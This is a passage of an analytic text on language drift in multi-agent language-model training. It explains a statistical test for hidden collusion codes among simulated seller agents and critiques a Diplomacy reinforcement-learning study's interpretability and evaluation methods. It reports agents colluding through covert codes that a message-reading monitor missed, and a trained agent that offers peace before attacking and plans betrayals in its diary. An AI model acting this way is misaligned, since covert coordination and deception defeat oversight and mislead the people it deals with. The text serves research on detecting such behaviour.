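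The distance between two sets of action probabilities, *p* and *q*, is their total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|.

The statistic is the partner's average distance minus the outsider's. Suppose rewording a message lowers the partner's chance of holding its price, rather than cutting it, from 90% to 30%. The partner's distance is then 0.60. If the outsider's chance falls only from 50% to 45%, its distance is 0.05 and the statistic is 0.55. Because a model's replies to the same prompt can vary, the test also subtracts the distance between two batches of replies to the unchanged message.

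Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all played by DeepSeek v4-flash. The agents were not trained together. Denamganaï prompted two sellers to cooperate and, in some markets, included a code in their prompts. A script generated the speaker's messages. Denamganaï ran ten markets for each condition and sampled 40 turns from those ten.

With the code, the gap was 0.59 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). It was 0.48 when the speaker also stated an intention that agreed with the code, and 0.53 when the stated intention contradicted it. In the three conditions without a code, the gap ranged from −0.10 to −0.01, and every interval included zero or ended at zero. These gaps are averages over many turns, so they don't give the test's detection rate or false-alarm rate for individual markets.

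In the study, a language model that read only messages flagged none of the 50 markets when it saw just the scripted speaker's messages. When it saw every seller's messages, it flagged 6 of the 10 markets that had only the code and 9 of the 10 in which nobody had instructions to collude. The unscripted sellers often discussed minimum prices openly, which may explain many of those flags.

The partner-outsider test detects only codes that depend on wording, so it would miss sellers whose shared incentives lead them to keep prices high without a code. If the agents were trained by self-play and the partner and outsider share the same weights, both may have learned the same convention during training, and the gap between them could disappear. An evaluator could use a checkpoint from before joint training as the outsider, but that checkpoint might react differently to rewording for reasons unrelated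 to the convention.

### Keeping a model close to its original language

Developers can discourage drift by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, π₀:

J = E[R] − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used this penalty in a game where a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to identify it. They also tried freezing the speaker's language model and training only a second component, which chose among 20 captions that the frozen model had written. This approach communicated better with people than the alternatives they tested.

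A KL penalty preserves more of the original model's behavior than a general fluency score does, because it compares the trained model's word probabilities with the original's in the same context. If the original translator rarely translates the French for "child" as "punk", the penalty discourages that substitution. But it also discourages useful changes, such as a shorter way of reporting a result, because it penalizes unusual messages whether or not they are a problem.

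*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies single-agent reasoning models trained on answers that a program can check. It proves that limiting drift must lower expected reward, and reports that a language penalty made text more readable but hurt performance. Yet in the translation game, the fluency reward improved the German score as well as the English. The theorem and this result can both hold, because a restriction that rules out the best possible policy may still help training find a better policy than it otherwise would. The extra language model also added information from more English text.

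Mixing in practice on human text, as the negotiation study did, involves a similar trade-off. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues found that giving this practice a low weight let the English drift. Higher weights stopped the drift but left the German score 0.9 to 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning. The follow-up study trained for longer and found that the English score suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps, which a shorter experiment would have missed. Increasing the weight only delayed the collapse and also lowered the German score.

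A model can stay close to its original wording and still use it differently. In *Deal or No Deal?*, the strongest negotiator also simulated possible continuations before speaking. It often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest it had learned from human dialogues that people rarely keep bargaining after those words.

A KL penalty may do little to prevent this. Suppose the original model would promise peace in a given situation and then attack 10% of the time. After training, it makes the same promise just as often and as fluently but attacks 90% of the time, so the promise no longer predicts peace. The promise itself adds nothing to the penalty. If a single token decides the attack, the change there adds 1.758 to the KL divergence. When β is 0.05 and the penalty is summed over tokens, this reduces the reward by only 0.088 units. Since attacks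 have become 80 percentage points more common, the change increases the net reward whenever an attack is worth more than about 0.11 units.

### How little researchers have measured in current models

The drift experiments described here used much smaller networks than today's language models, and mostly very short messages. They don't show whether a large model's stronger grasp of English would slow drift, or whether its ability to learn new conventions would speed it up. Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy run produced language switching and garbled text, and OpenAI's review of a 2026 training run describes unauthorised communication between agents. Neither observation alone shows whether words changed meaning during training.

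Work on conversations between current models usually studies how language changes within a conversation, which can happen without any change to the weights. *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions* simulated 7,500 discussions in which models had to agree on how to categorise text. The models' wording and meaning became more alike over successive rounds.

Cross-play between saved checkpoints could test whether the agents' language changes during training. Suppose an early speaker and an early listener succeed together in 85% of games and a late pair succeeds in 90%, but the late speaker and the early listener succeed in only 60%. The early listener's limited ability can't explain the drop, because it did well with the early speaker. The late speaker must be sending messages that the early listener can't use as well. Asking people to act on the same messages would help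 show whether the late speaker is using a private convention or clear English that the early listener never learned to follow.

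## Reading a whole training run: the Diplomacy study

A researcher who runs a cross-play test or measures positive listening first has to decide which behaviour to count. Yan and colleagues instead searched their Diplomacy transcripts for whatever had changed during training. They labelled each token with concepts from a sparse autoencoder and looked for concepts that became more or less common. They also had language models summarise the games in stages and propose hypotheses about what changed. Both methods use only the transcripts, so neither needs the trained model's weights.

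### The game, the agent and the reward

In Diplomacy, each player controls one of seven European powers at the start of the twentieth century. The board has 34 supply centres, and a power can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it holds. All players reveal their orders at the same time. To dislodge a defender, an attacking unit usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. The game has "no dice and no luck" (Duffy, 2026, *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*), so players rely on strategy and persuasion. In the "full-press" version, they negotiate by public and private messages before moving, and no rule makes them keep their agreements.

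The study builds on software from *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) that lets language models play the game from text alone. For each unit, the software lists the neighbouring territories, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't control. Duffy and colleagues found that general-purpose models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other without any training on the game. A betrayal late in a training run is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model learned to betray during training.

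Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, about 22 billion of them active for any one token. They chose it because it was the most capable open model their training provider offered. Training changed only an adapter attached to the model. On each turn, the agent writes text and can call tools that show the board, list its units or legal orders, send messages, submit orders, open the rulebook or end the phase. It can also write in a private diary and read it later. For example, the agent might offer Germany a demilitarised zone, note in its diary that it plans to attack anyway, and then submit orders to attack.

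The reward has several parts:

- Gaining a supply centre earns 1.0, and losing one costs 1.0.
- In each phase, the agent earns 0.2 for every centre it holds above its starting number.
- Each message earns 0.02 during movement phases, but there is a penalty of 0.05 for messages in the phases for retreats and adjustments.
- Each malformed tool call costs 0.1.

Suppose the agent plays France, which starts with three centres. It captures two more in phase 4, keeps them until the game stops after phase 10, and sends 40 messages during movement phases. The agent earns 2.0 for the captures, 0.8 for the messages, and 2.8 for holding the extra centres (0.4 in each of seven phases), for a total of 5.6. Making the same captures in phase 10 would reduce the total to 3.2, so the reward favours early expansion. The agent earns as much for fifty messages as for one capture, not counting the bonus for holding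 the new centre.

The reward includes nothing for winning the game. Each game year has two movement phases, plus other phases when needed, so ten phases cover at most five years. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark games could last until 1925, about 25 years after the start. The training run therefore shows how the agent learned to play the early game, and would not show behaviour that develops only in the endgame.

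### The games and the opponents

In each of two runs, the agent played eight groups of 16 games at each of 25 training steps, for a total of 3,200 trajectories per run. The agent improved in only one of the runs. From that run, Yan and colleagues randomly selected six groups per step and six trajectories per group, which gave the 900 trajectories used in the main analysis. The transcripts include the agent's reasoning, messages and tool calls.

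Yan and colleagues do not say which models played the other six powers or whether those models were also learning. A likely answer is in *Diplomacy RL*, a model card (the description published with a model) from Good Start Labs, where two of the study's authors work. It describes an agent trained to play France against six frozen copies of xAI's Grok-4-fast.

The card matches the study in model size, learning rate, number of training steps, grouping of games and main reward terms. But it does not name the study, and some details differ. For instance, the card has a limit of 32,000 tokens per trajectory, while the trajectory length reported in the study is about 50,000. The card also lists a penalty for exceeding the limit, which does not appear in the study. The two documents may describe the same run, but neither establishes this.

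If the opponents were frozen, the study would show how one agent learned to play among six fixed ones, but not how agents that learn together change each other.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, one number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder converts the vector **x** into a much longer vector **z**, in which most entries are zero:

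z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of **z** is one feature's activation, a measure of how strongly that feature is present.

For example, suppose x = (2, 1) and three features have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), each with an offset of −1.5. Multiplying and adding gives 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0 and 0, so only the first feature is active.

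A second set of weights, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original vector from the features:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. The network therefore has to describe each token accurately with only a few features. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

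Sparse autoencoders are trained on activations from a language model processing ordinary text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the researchers ran a model over a large collection of web text, saved the activations at one layer, and trained on between 5 million and 50 million of these vectors. They varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between using few features and reconstructing the vectors accurately. No setting stood out as the right one, which they take as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into features.

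Yan and colleagues used a pretrained autoencoder from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection built for Google's Gemma 3 models. It turns each 5,376-number activation vector from the middle layer of the 27-billion-parameter model into about 262,000 features. It uses JumpReLU, a version of the standard ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero.

### Labelling one model's text with another model

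This autoencoder works on Gemma's activations, but a Qwen model wrote the transcripts, so Yan and colleagues ran the finished transcripts through Gemma. If a message mentions an emperor, Gemma's activations will reflect that regardless of which model wrote the message, and a feature for royalty can become active.

Gemma and the autoencoder are the same for every training step, so a lasting rise in a feature has to come from a change in the text. If the researchers had used the trained model's own activations, a rise could also have come from changes in how that model represents the text.

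*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) calls this kind of analysis "purely descriptive". The autoencoder learned its features from outside text, so Yan and colleagues could not have shaped them to fit the Diplomacy games, but it may also lack a feature for a tactic peculiar to Diplomacy. The features describe only what the agent wrote, so this method would not reveal a betrayal that the agent planned without writing about it. Crosscoders address a different question by comparing the internal activations of different checkpoints.

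### One trajectory, step by step

Yan and colleagues first divide a trajectory into tokens and then into windows of 1,024 tokens, each starting 512 tokens after the last. A trajectory of 50,000 tokens gives about 97 windows. Gemma has little context for tokens near the start of a window, but because the windows overlap, those tokens also appear in the second half of the previous window, with at least 512 tokens before them.

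With ten phases in 50,000 tokens, the average phase is 5,000 tokens long, and one window covers about a fifth of it, so Gemma would rarely process a promise and the attack that breaks it in the same window. Features can therefore pick up the language of promises or attacks much more easily than the relation between them.

For each token, the researchers keep up to 100 of the strongest features, fewer than one in 2,600 of all features. This produces about 6 billion activation values across the data. They discard the values for text the agent did not write, including its instructions, updates from the game and responses from tools. Otherwise, if an opponent called itself an emperor, the agent could appear to have done so.

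The next step reduces each feature to one number per trajectory. Suppose the agent wrote only eight tokens, on which a feature had the values 0, 3, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0. Yan and colleagues summarise such a list in four ways:

| Method | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | Whether the feature appeared at all |
| Maximum | 5 | Its strongest appearance |
| Mean | 1 | Its average strength per token |
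| Sum | 8 | Its total over the trajectory |

The sum, mean, maximum and binary value can change differently when trajectories get longer. According to Good Start Labs, the average number of turns per game in their run rose from 117 at step 0 to 221 at step 24, an 89% increase. If an agent wrote 89% more text in exactly the same style, its sums would rise by 89% and its means would stay the same. A longer game also gives a rare feature more chances to appear, which can raise the binary value and the maximum.

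Finally, the researchers measure whether each feature rises or falls with training step. One of their measures is Spearman correlation, which replaces values with their ranks. Suppose a feature has activations of 2, 1, 4, 5 and 9 at steps 1 to 5. The ranks of the activations are 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting the ranks of the steps leaves differences of 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, whose squares add up to 2. With *n* values and no ties, the correlation is

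ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

A value of 1 would mean the feature rose at every step, and −1 that it always fell. If the last activation were 900 instead of 9, the result would still be 0.9, so one extreme game can't dominate the result. In the study, each trajectory contributes its own point. Many points therefore share a training step, and the calculation has to handle ties.

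The other measure uses isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never reverses direction. To fit a rising curve to the example, it would replace the first two values with their average, 1.5, and leave the rest unchanged. Each feature gets eight scores, one for each combination of the two measures and four ways of summarising a trajectory. Both measures detect change in one direction, so they can miss a habit that appears and then vanishes. For example, activations of 1, 5, 9, 5 and 1 have a Spearman correlation of zero.

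About 60% of the features had a positive Spearman correlation with training step. If that figure is based on sums, longer games could explain part of it, because they would raise many features at once without any change in style.

### From features to Meta-Features

High-scoring features are known only by number, so Yan and colleagues used a language model to work out what they represent, a technique called automatic interpretation or "autointerp". The model receives passages in which a feature was active, with the relevant tokens marked. It describes the tokens, their contexts and what they might reveal about the agent's behaviour.

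The model also rates each feature from 1 to 5 on how consistent its tokens are, how consistent their contexts are, and how interesting the feature is for understanding the agent. The instructions give possessive words such as "our" and "your" in alliance proposals as an example of a 5 for interest, and apostrophes and quotation marks in random places as an example of a 1. Yan and colleagues drop features that score below 3 for interest. This removes a lot of clutter, but a language model's ratings then affect which changes people see.

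Many of the remaining features reveal little on their own, even when described correctly. Yan and colleagues therefore added a step called Meta-Autointerp, in which a language model groups features that describe similar behaviour. The model must group rising and falling features separately and describe each group with specific words and contexts. Each group, called a Meta-Feature, comes with a hypothesis, such as "agents increasingly issue ultimatums as training progresses".

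Their main example is a Meta-Feature for Napoleon, which combines four features that rose during training, including ones for references to Napoleon, royal titles and empire. If only the references to Napoleon had increased, the agent might just have picked up a stock phrase. The rise in all four features suggests that the agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona in its diplomacy.

To follow the Meta-Feature over time, the researchers sum each component's activations in a trajectory and average the four sums. If the sums were 8, 4, 0 and 12, the trajectory would score 6. The features for empire and royal titles both rose sharply at step 13, so an observer can start by reading the transcripts from that step.

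The reward does not directly favor sounding like an emperor. The persona may have appeared by chance in some high-scoring games and been reinforced by GRPO along with everything else the agent wrote in them. Grand language may also have helped in negotiations. The rise in activations fits both explanations.

### Summarising the run in stages

The other method starts with whole games instead of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, shortens each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000. It is instructed to write a timeline of every phase, with exact quotations from the agent's messages and diary entries.

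Gemini then combines the 36 summaries from each training step into one summary of about 10,000 tokens. Its instructions are to identify what the games had in common, what separated the best from the worst, and whether any new strategies appeared. Each quotation must include its trajectory's identifier so that a person can trace it back.

Together, the two stages reduce about 1.8 million tokens per training step to 10,000, or an average of about 280 per game. A strategy common to most of the games can survive this compression, but an odd phrase in a single game probably won't.

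In the last stage, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received 50 of these summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the agent changed. The successful run had only 25 steps, so the 50 summaries must cover both runs. The two methods therefore worked from slightly different material, which makes their findings harder to compare.

### What each method found

The table lists changes that Yan and colleagues hypothesised using each method. The hypothesis is that the behaviour became more common, unless the entry says "fewer".

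| Area | From features | From summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Imperial role-play, ultimatums, assertions of military strength | A defiant or dictatorial tone, including ultimatums |
| Negotiation | Alliances against a shared enemy, explicit exchanges, formal non-aggression pacts, claims to "my" and "your" territory | Offers of peace just before an attack |
| Strategy | Analysis of other players' incentives, reflection on the agent's own manipulation | Attacks on Germany, riskier openings, fewer early eliminations |
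| Errors | Messages in foreign languages, garbled text, fewer tool errors | Fewer invalid orders caused by trouble with the order tool |

The features also marked places where the agent corrected itself while reasoning, with phrases such as "Wait", and where it asked questions to learn other players' plans.

Most of the patterns found with the features are visible in a short passage. A reader can recognise a royal title, a switch into Italian or a string of garbled characters without knowing what happened earlier in the game. The summaries were better suited to patterns that span several phases. To see that the agent had turned against Germany, for example, a reader has to connect its moves into Burgundy or Munich with its repeated refusals of German offers. If Germany was a frozen copy of Grok, the agent may have learned that this opponent was easy to attack, rather than that attacking Germany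 is generally a good strategy for France.

Deception appears in both columns in different forms. The features picked up passages in which the agent reflected on its own manipulation, often like those in its diary. The summaries suggested that it increasingly proposed peace and then attacked. An agent could do this without ever writing about it, in which case probably only the summaries would reveal it.

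Both methods suggested that the agent made fewer errors with its tools, which is unsurprising because malformed calls reduced the reward. The reward doesn't so obviously explain the garbled text and the changes of language. The run had no KL penalty, so neither was directly penalized.

The hypothesis about a defiant tone, one of Claude's 14, may partly reflect the instructions Claude received. They included a nearly identical sample answer, which described an "aggressive and defiant diplomatic tone" with ultimatums and rejected demands. The features provide some separate support, since they also pointed to more ultimatums and their activations did not depend on the sample answer.

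## Testing whether the Diplomacy findings hold

A hypothesis such as "the agent increasingly issues ultimatums" can sound right and still be false. Yan and colleagues tested their hypotheses by asking experts to rate them, and by checking whether they helped language models and people tell early passages from late ones. The experts gave their highest ratings to the hypotheses from the summaries, but those hypotheses did worst in the tests with language models and with people.

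### Expert ratings

Three developers who had worked on the training environment rated 54 hypotheses. Fourteen came from the summaries, 20 were Meta-Features, and 20 were single features picked at random from the 200 most strongly correlated with training step. Each hypothesis came with an explanation and three examples, and the raters didn't know which method had produced it. They answered yes or no on whether each hypothesis helped them understand how behaviour changed over training, and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

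| Source | Helpful | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% |
| Meta-Features | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% |

The five-point gap in helpfulness between summaries and Meta-Features could easily be due to chance, since the percentages come from only 42 and 60 answers. The 22-point gap between Meta-Features and single features is more convincing, and suggests that grouping features made them easier to understand. But neither question was about whether a hypothesis was true, and three examples are too few to establish a trend.

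### Language models as judges

A true hypothesis about training should help someone tell early transcripts from late ones. Yan and colleagues used three language models as judges. They gave the judges pairs of 250-token passages, one from early in the run and one from late, and asked which came later. The judges answered both with and without a hypothesis, such as "royal titles become more common". The uplift is their accuracy with the hypothesis minus their accuracy without it.

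The researchers tested whether an uplift was significant using McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. Suppose a hypothesis turns 14 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones. If the hypothesis had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the uplift is significant at the 5% level.

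Of the 29 Meta-Features, 26 gave a significant uplift, as did 9 of the 20 single features and 3 of the 14 hypotheses from the summaries. One or two of the 29 Meta-Features would pass by chance, so their descriptions clearly matched something in the passages.

The judges also agreed with each other much more when they had a hypothesis. Fleiss' kappa rescales the share of agreeing pairs of judges, P, so that 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement:

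κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_e is the agreement expected by chance. With a hypothesis, all three judges gave the same answer 71% of the time. In the other 29% of cases two judges agreed and the third did not, so one pair of judges in three agreed. P is then 0.71 + 0.29/3 ≈ 0.81. If P_e is 0.5, κ is about 0.61, which matches the reported value. Without a hypothesis, κ was 0.04.

Yan and colleagues take this agreement as a reason to pool the judges' answers, but the more closely judges agree, the less independent evidence they provide. By the usual correction for correlated answers, 300 answers from three judges with a κ of 0.61 are equivalent to about 135 independent ones, so pooling can make an uplift look more significant than it is.

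### Passages that fit the hypothesis

A bigger problem is how the researchers picked the passages. For a hypothesis that a behaviour increased, they centred the late passage on a point where the relevant feature was strongly active, and the early passage on a random point in the agent's text. Hypotheses from the summaries have no feature, so the researchers instead used a quotation that a language model had selected to illustrate the hypothesis.

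Suppose royal titles appear in 10% of passages at every stage of training, so the hypothesis that they increase is false. The late passage contains a title because the researchers picked it for that reason, and the early passage contains one only 10% of the time. A judge that picks the passage with the title is right in the 90% of pairs where only the late passage has one. In the other 10%, both passages have titles and the judge has to guess. Its accuracy is

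0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 95%.

More generally, if a share *e* of early passages contain the behaviour, the accuracy is 1 − e/2. This formula doesn't include the rate late in training, so the accuracy can't show whether the behaviour became more common. If both passages are instead chosen at random and a share *l* of late passages contain the behaviour, the accuracy is ½ + (l − e)/2, which is above 50% only if the behaviour became more common.

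| Share of passages with the behaviour, early → late | Accuracy if the late passage is picked for the behaviour | Accuracy if both passages are random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 10% | 95% | 50% |
| 10% → 30% | 95% | 60% |
| 50% → 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% → 10% | 85% | 40% |

In the last row, judges given the hypothesis that a behaviour increased would do well even though the behaviour had become much rarer. Agreement among the judges doesn't guard against this either. When all three gave the same answer with a hypothesis, they were right 97% of the time, but they could also agree and be right by all picking the passage with the royal title, even if titles had never become more common.

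Yan and colleagues compared this sampling with fully random sampling. The average uplift for single features was 8.0 points when they picked one passage for the behaviour and 7.0 points when they picked both at random. For hypotheses from the summaries, it was 8.3 points either way. If the uplift came only from how they picked the passages, it should have vanished with random sampling, so this is good evidence that some of these hypotheses describe real differences between early and late text.

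However, the comparison leaves out Meta-Features, which account for 26 of the 38 significant results. It also gives only averages, so it doesn't show which hypotheses would still pass. The researchers kept the original sampling because it matched their study with people and because random passages require more samples to give a reliable result.

The share of Meta-Features that passed was about the same when the researchers looked for behaviour linked to high reward, or to the difference between the two runs, instead of to training step. It also varied little between Gemma models and layers. These results could mean that the method works well in all these settings, or that the test passes almost any behaviour a judge can recognise. One way to find out would be to build Meta-Features from features that did not change during training and count how many pass. *Null Controls Are Necessary but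 Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of procedures for accepting such findings, includes controls of this kind, such as a random direction in the model's activation space.

### The same task with people

Yan and colleagues gave the same task to 32 volunteers, using 12 Meta-Features and six hypotheses from the summaries. Each person judged five pairs of passages without a hypothesis, then the same five pairs with one. The study collected 277 responses. The table shows seven of the 18 results, with changes in percentage points.

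| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with hypothesis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to "my" and "your" territory | Features | 100% | +52 |
| Attacks on Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Imperial role-play | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Explicit exchanges | Features | 46% | −2 |
| Peace offers before an attack | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Messages in foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Less trouble with the order tool | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

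Across all 18 hypotheses, accuracy changed by less than one point on average. The 12 Meta-Features raised it by about 9 points on average, and seven of them helped. The hypotheses from the summaries lowered it by an average of 16.5 points, and only the one about Germany helped.

These figures are very imprecise. If half of the responses came with a hypothesis, there were about eight such responses per hypothesis, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 35 percentage points either way. Each hypothesis was tested on only five pairs, so one misleading pair could affect several people's answers. The negative results are just as uncertain, and the evidence that particular features are, in the abstract's words, "worse than useless to humans" is weak.

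The published changes in accuracy also seem to use one baseline for every hypothesis, because subtracting each change from its accuracy always gives 47% or 48%. The study describes a different comparison, between accuracy on the same pairs with and without a hypothesis. If people got 20% right on a difficult set of pairs without help and 30% with a hypothesis, the hypothesis helped by 10 points, but a comparison with the overall baseline of 48% would show a loss of 18 points.

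### Why approval and usefulness came apart

An expert can find a hypothesis helpful because it is clear, interesting and plausible, but it helps someone date a passage only if it is true and the passage shows the behaviour. The hypothesis that early eliminations became rarer is clear and would interest a developer, but a 250-token passage will seldom show whether France was later eliminated. Yan and colleagues suggest that short passages particularly disadvantaged the hypotheses from the summaries, which tend to describe whole games.

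The rating instructions may have influenced the experts too. The example of a helpful hypothesis in the instructions was that the agent increasingly uses "strategic deception to mislead opponents". One hypothesis from the summaries made nearly the same claim, and people were right only 25% of the time when they used it.

All three hypotheses about a behaviour becoming rarer lowered accuracy, by 23, 28 and 48 points, possibly because participants misapplied them. To use them correctly, participants had to pick the passage that did *not* show the behaviour, rather than the one that matched the description. Foreign languages posed a different problem, because several pairs contained no foreign text. According to the study, the sampling was meant to show participants relevant examples, so the features may have responded to something other than foreign languages.

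*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found a similar gap between approval and usefulness for other kinds of explanation. The study tested whether five methods of explaining a classifier helped people predict its output on new cases, using 2,166 responses from students with training in computer science or statistics. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. They rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Even with about 180 to 320 responses for each method and type of data, the margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so eight responses can establish little.

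In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted the model's output only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help, even for a simple linear model.

People can do better when they only have to recognise a feature. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) gave five medical experts descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and asked whether each feature would be active in a given passage. Their combined judgement was right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers chose from the 60 features with the highest interpretability scores, so this was a favourable test. Recognising a feature, such as a royal title, also doesn't help someone tell when in training a passage was written if the feature is equally common throughout.

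### Choosing among 262,000 features

Yan and colleagues searched about 262,000 features for ones that changed with training step. At a 5% significance level, about 13,100 of them would pass by chance even if none had changed. A feature that ranks near the top of this search therefore needs a much stronger correlation with training step to count as evidence of change than one chosen in advance.

If the 900 trajectories were independent and a feature had no real trend, its Spearman correlation with training step would usually lie between −0.07 and 0.07. The largest correlation among 262,000 such features would be about 0.15 by chance, so a correlation of 0.5 would be convincing. But trajectories from the same step come from the same policy. If a feature's average varies between steps for reasons specific to this run, there are effectively 25 data points instead of 900, and the largest correlation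 could reach nearly 0.8 by chance. Such a feature did change in this run but might not change in another.

A statistical method called knockoffs can limit the number of false findings. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to features that might help classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each feature gets a synthetic copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no information about the reviews beyond what the original features provide. A classifier then uses both sets, giving feature *j* the weight β_j and its copy the weight β̃_j. The score is

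W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|.

An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of features below −t estimates how many above t are false. The method picks the lowest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where *q* is the tolerated share of false findings. With *q* at 10%, 129 of 512 features passed. That threshold allows at most 11 features on the negative side, since 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is just over 10%.

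Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail because its effect is too small to detect. The guarantee assumes that the synthetic copies reproduce the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which only roughly fits features that are usually zero. This version of the method also needs more examples than features, so with 900 Diplomacy trajectories, researchers would first have to reduce 262,000 features to fewer than 900, using a rule that doesn't depend on training step.

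A simpler safeguard is to find features in one set of trajectories and test them in another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses separate portions of its text to train the autoencoder, score features and test them. The features that initially looked most selective involved words that appeared only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, so the researchers required at least 60 appearances. The Diplomacy study's main analysis used 900 of the successful run's 3,200 trajectories, so the other 2,300 could serve as a test set. Testing on them would show whether a trend holds across that run, but only further runs could show whether training tends to produce it.

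### The effect of longer games

Summed activations also rise when games are longer, and Yan and colleagues found that summing activations and using Spearman correlation produced the highest share of significant Meta-Features. But the judges saw passages of equal length, so longer games could not directly explain those results.

The keyword counts provide better evidence for some features. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 20 to 50 keywords per feature, and the researchers counted them in the agent's messages, diary entries and other text, adjusting for the amount of text. These counts closely tracked the activations over training. The researchers plotted them for references to Napoleon, aristocratic titles and imperial language. Because the counts are adjusted for the amount of text, the growth of the imperial persona was probably not just a result of longer games.

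Adjusting for length doesn't account for what the extra text is about. If the trained agent survives longer and conquers more territory, more of its messages will come from positions where it has large armies. Assertions of military strength could then become more common, even if the agent would have made them just as often in the same position before training. Comparing passages from the same phase, in games where France holds the same number of supply centres, would help separate the effect of stronger positions from a change in how the agent talks.

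### An early sign of a failed run

One of the two runs failed to improve, so Yan and colleagues could look for early signs of the failure. The runs earned similar rewards until step 9. At each step, they trained a classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game came from. Its AUROC was at least 0.8 from step 6 onward and nearly perfect after step 9.

A single feature, which corresponded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, accounted for this result. It changed sharply from step 6 in the successful run, where the agent learned to use the tool, and stayed about the same in the failed run, where the agent did not.

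The explanation is plausible and gives developers something specific to fix, but it is weak evidence that features can predict failure. The classifier learned to tell one run from the other, and any lasting difference between them would have been enough for that, such as a greeting used more often in one run. With only one failed run and one successful run, even a measure unrelated to failure has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

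The researchers also identified this feature after they knew which run had failed. They had so many features to choose from that some would separate the runs before the rewards did, whatever caused the failure. A developer with only the failed run would have seen a flat line at step 6, and would have recognised it as a warning only if they already knew that the feature should have changed by then.

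The sparse autoencoder was useful for identifying which tool to check. Once someone suspects that tool, counting correct calls to it is simpler than running the autoencoder. To test the autoencoder as a warning system, the researchers would have to choose the feature and an alarm threshold in advance, then apply them to new runs. Zhao and colleagues tested their log-based monitors on hundreds of runs.

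### Duplicate messages and diary entries

There is firmer support for the finding that the agent came to duplicate both its messages, which earned a bonus, and its diary entries, which did not. The researchers checked both behaviours by searching the text for patterns with regular expressions. The results matched the features for the two behaviours, so this finding does not depend on a language model's interpretation or on how anyone selected passages.

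The cause is less clear. In the abstract of the conference version, Yan and colleagues say that rewarded behaviour generalised to similar but unrewarded actions. GRPO could produce this effect if a tendency to repeat text led to extra messages and extra diary entries in the same games, because the bonus for the messages would then have strengthened both behaviours.

Training may instead have made the agent more repetitive in general. The single agents in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* also began repeating their own sentences, although their tasks gave no reward per message. If so, the duplicate diary entries might have appeared even without the message bonus. Training again without the bonus would help distinguish the two explanations.

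### Putting the hypotheses in a prompt

Finally, Yan and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses could improve an untrained agent's play. They added descriptions of ten behaviours, each with three examples, to the prompt of the original Qwen model playing France. The agent played ten games with this prompt and ten with the standard one. Its average score was about 14% higher with the additions (43.65 versus 38.20).

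The study reports a *t* statistic of 2.91 and a *p*-value of 0.006, but these don't match the other figures. The scores have stated spreads of ±8.06 and ±2.24. If these are standard deviations and each condition had ten games, then

t = 5.45 / √[(8.06² + 2.24²) / 10] = 5.45 / 2.65 ≈ 2.06.

The *p*-value is then between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on whether the test assumes equal variances, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. With 20 games in each condition, the same formula gives *t* = 2.91. There may have been 40 games in all, or the calculation may have used the total of 20 as the number in each condition. If the spreads are standard errors rather than standard deviations, *t* is only 0.65.

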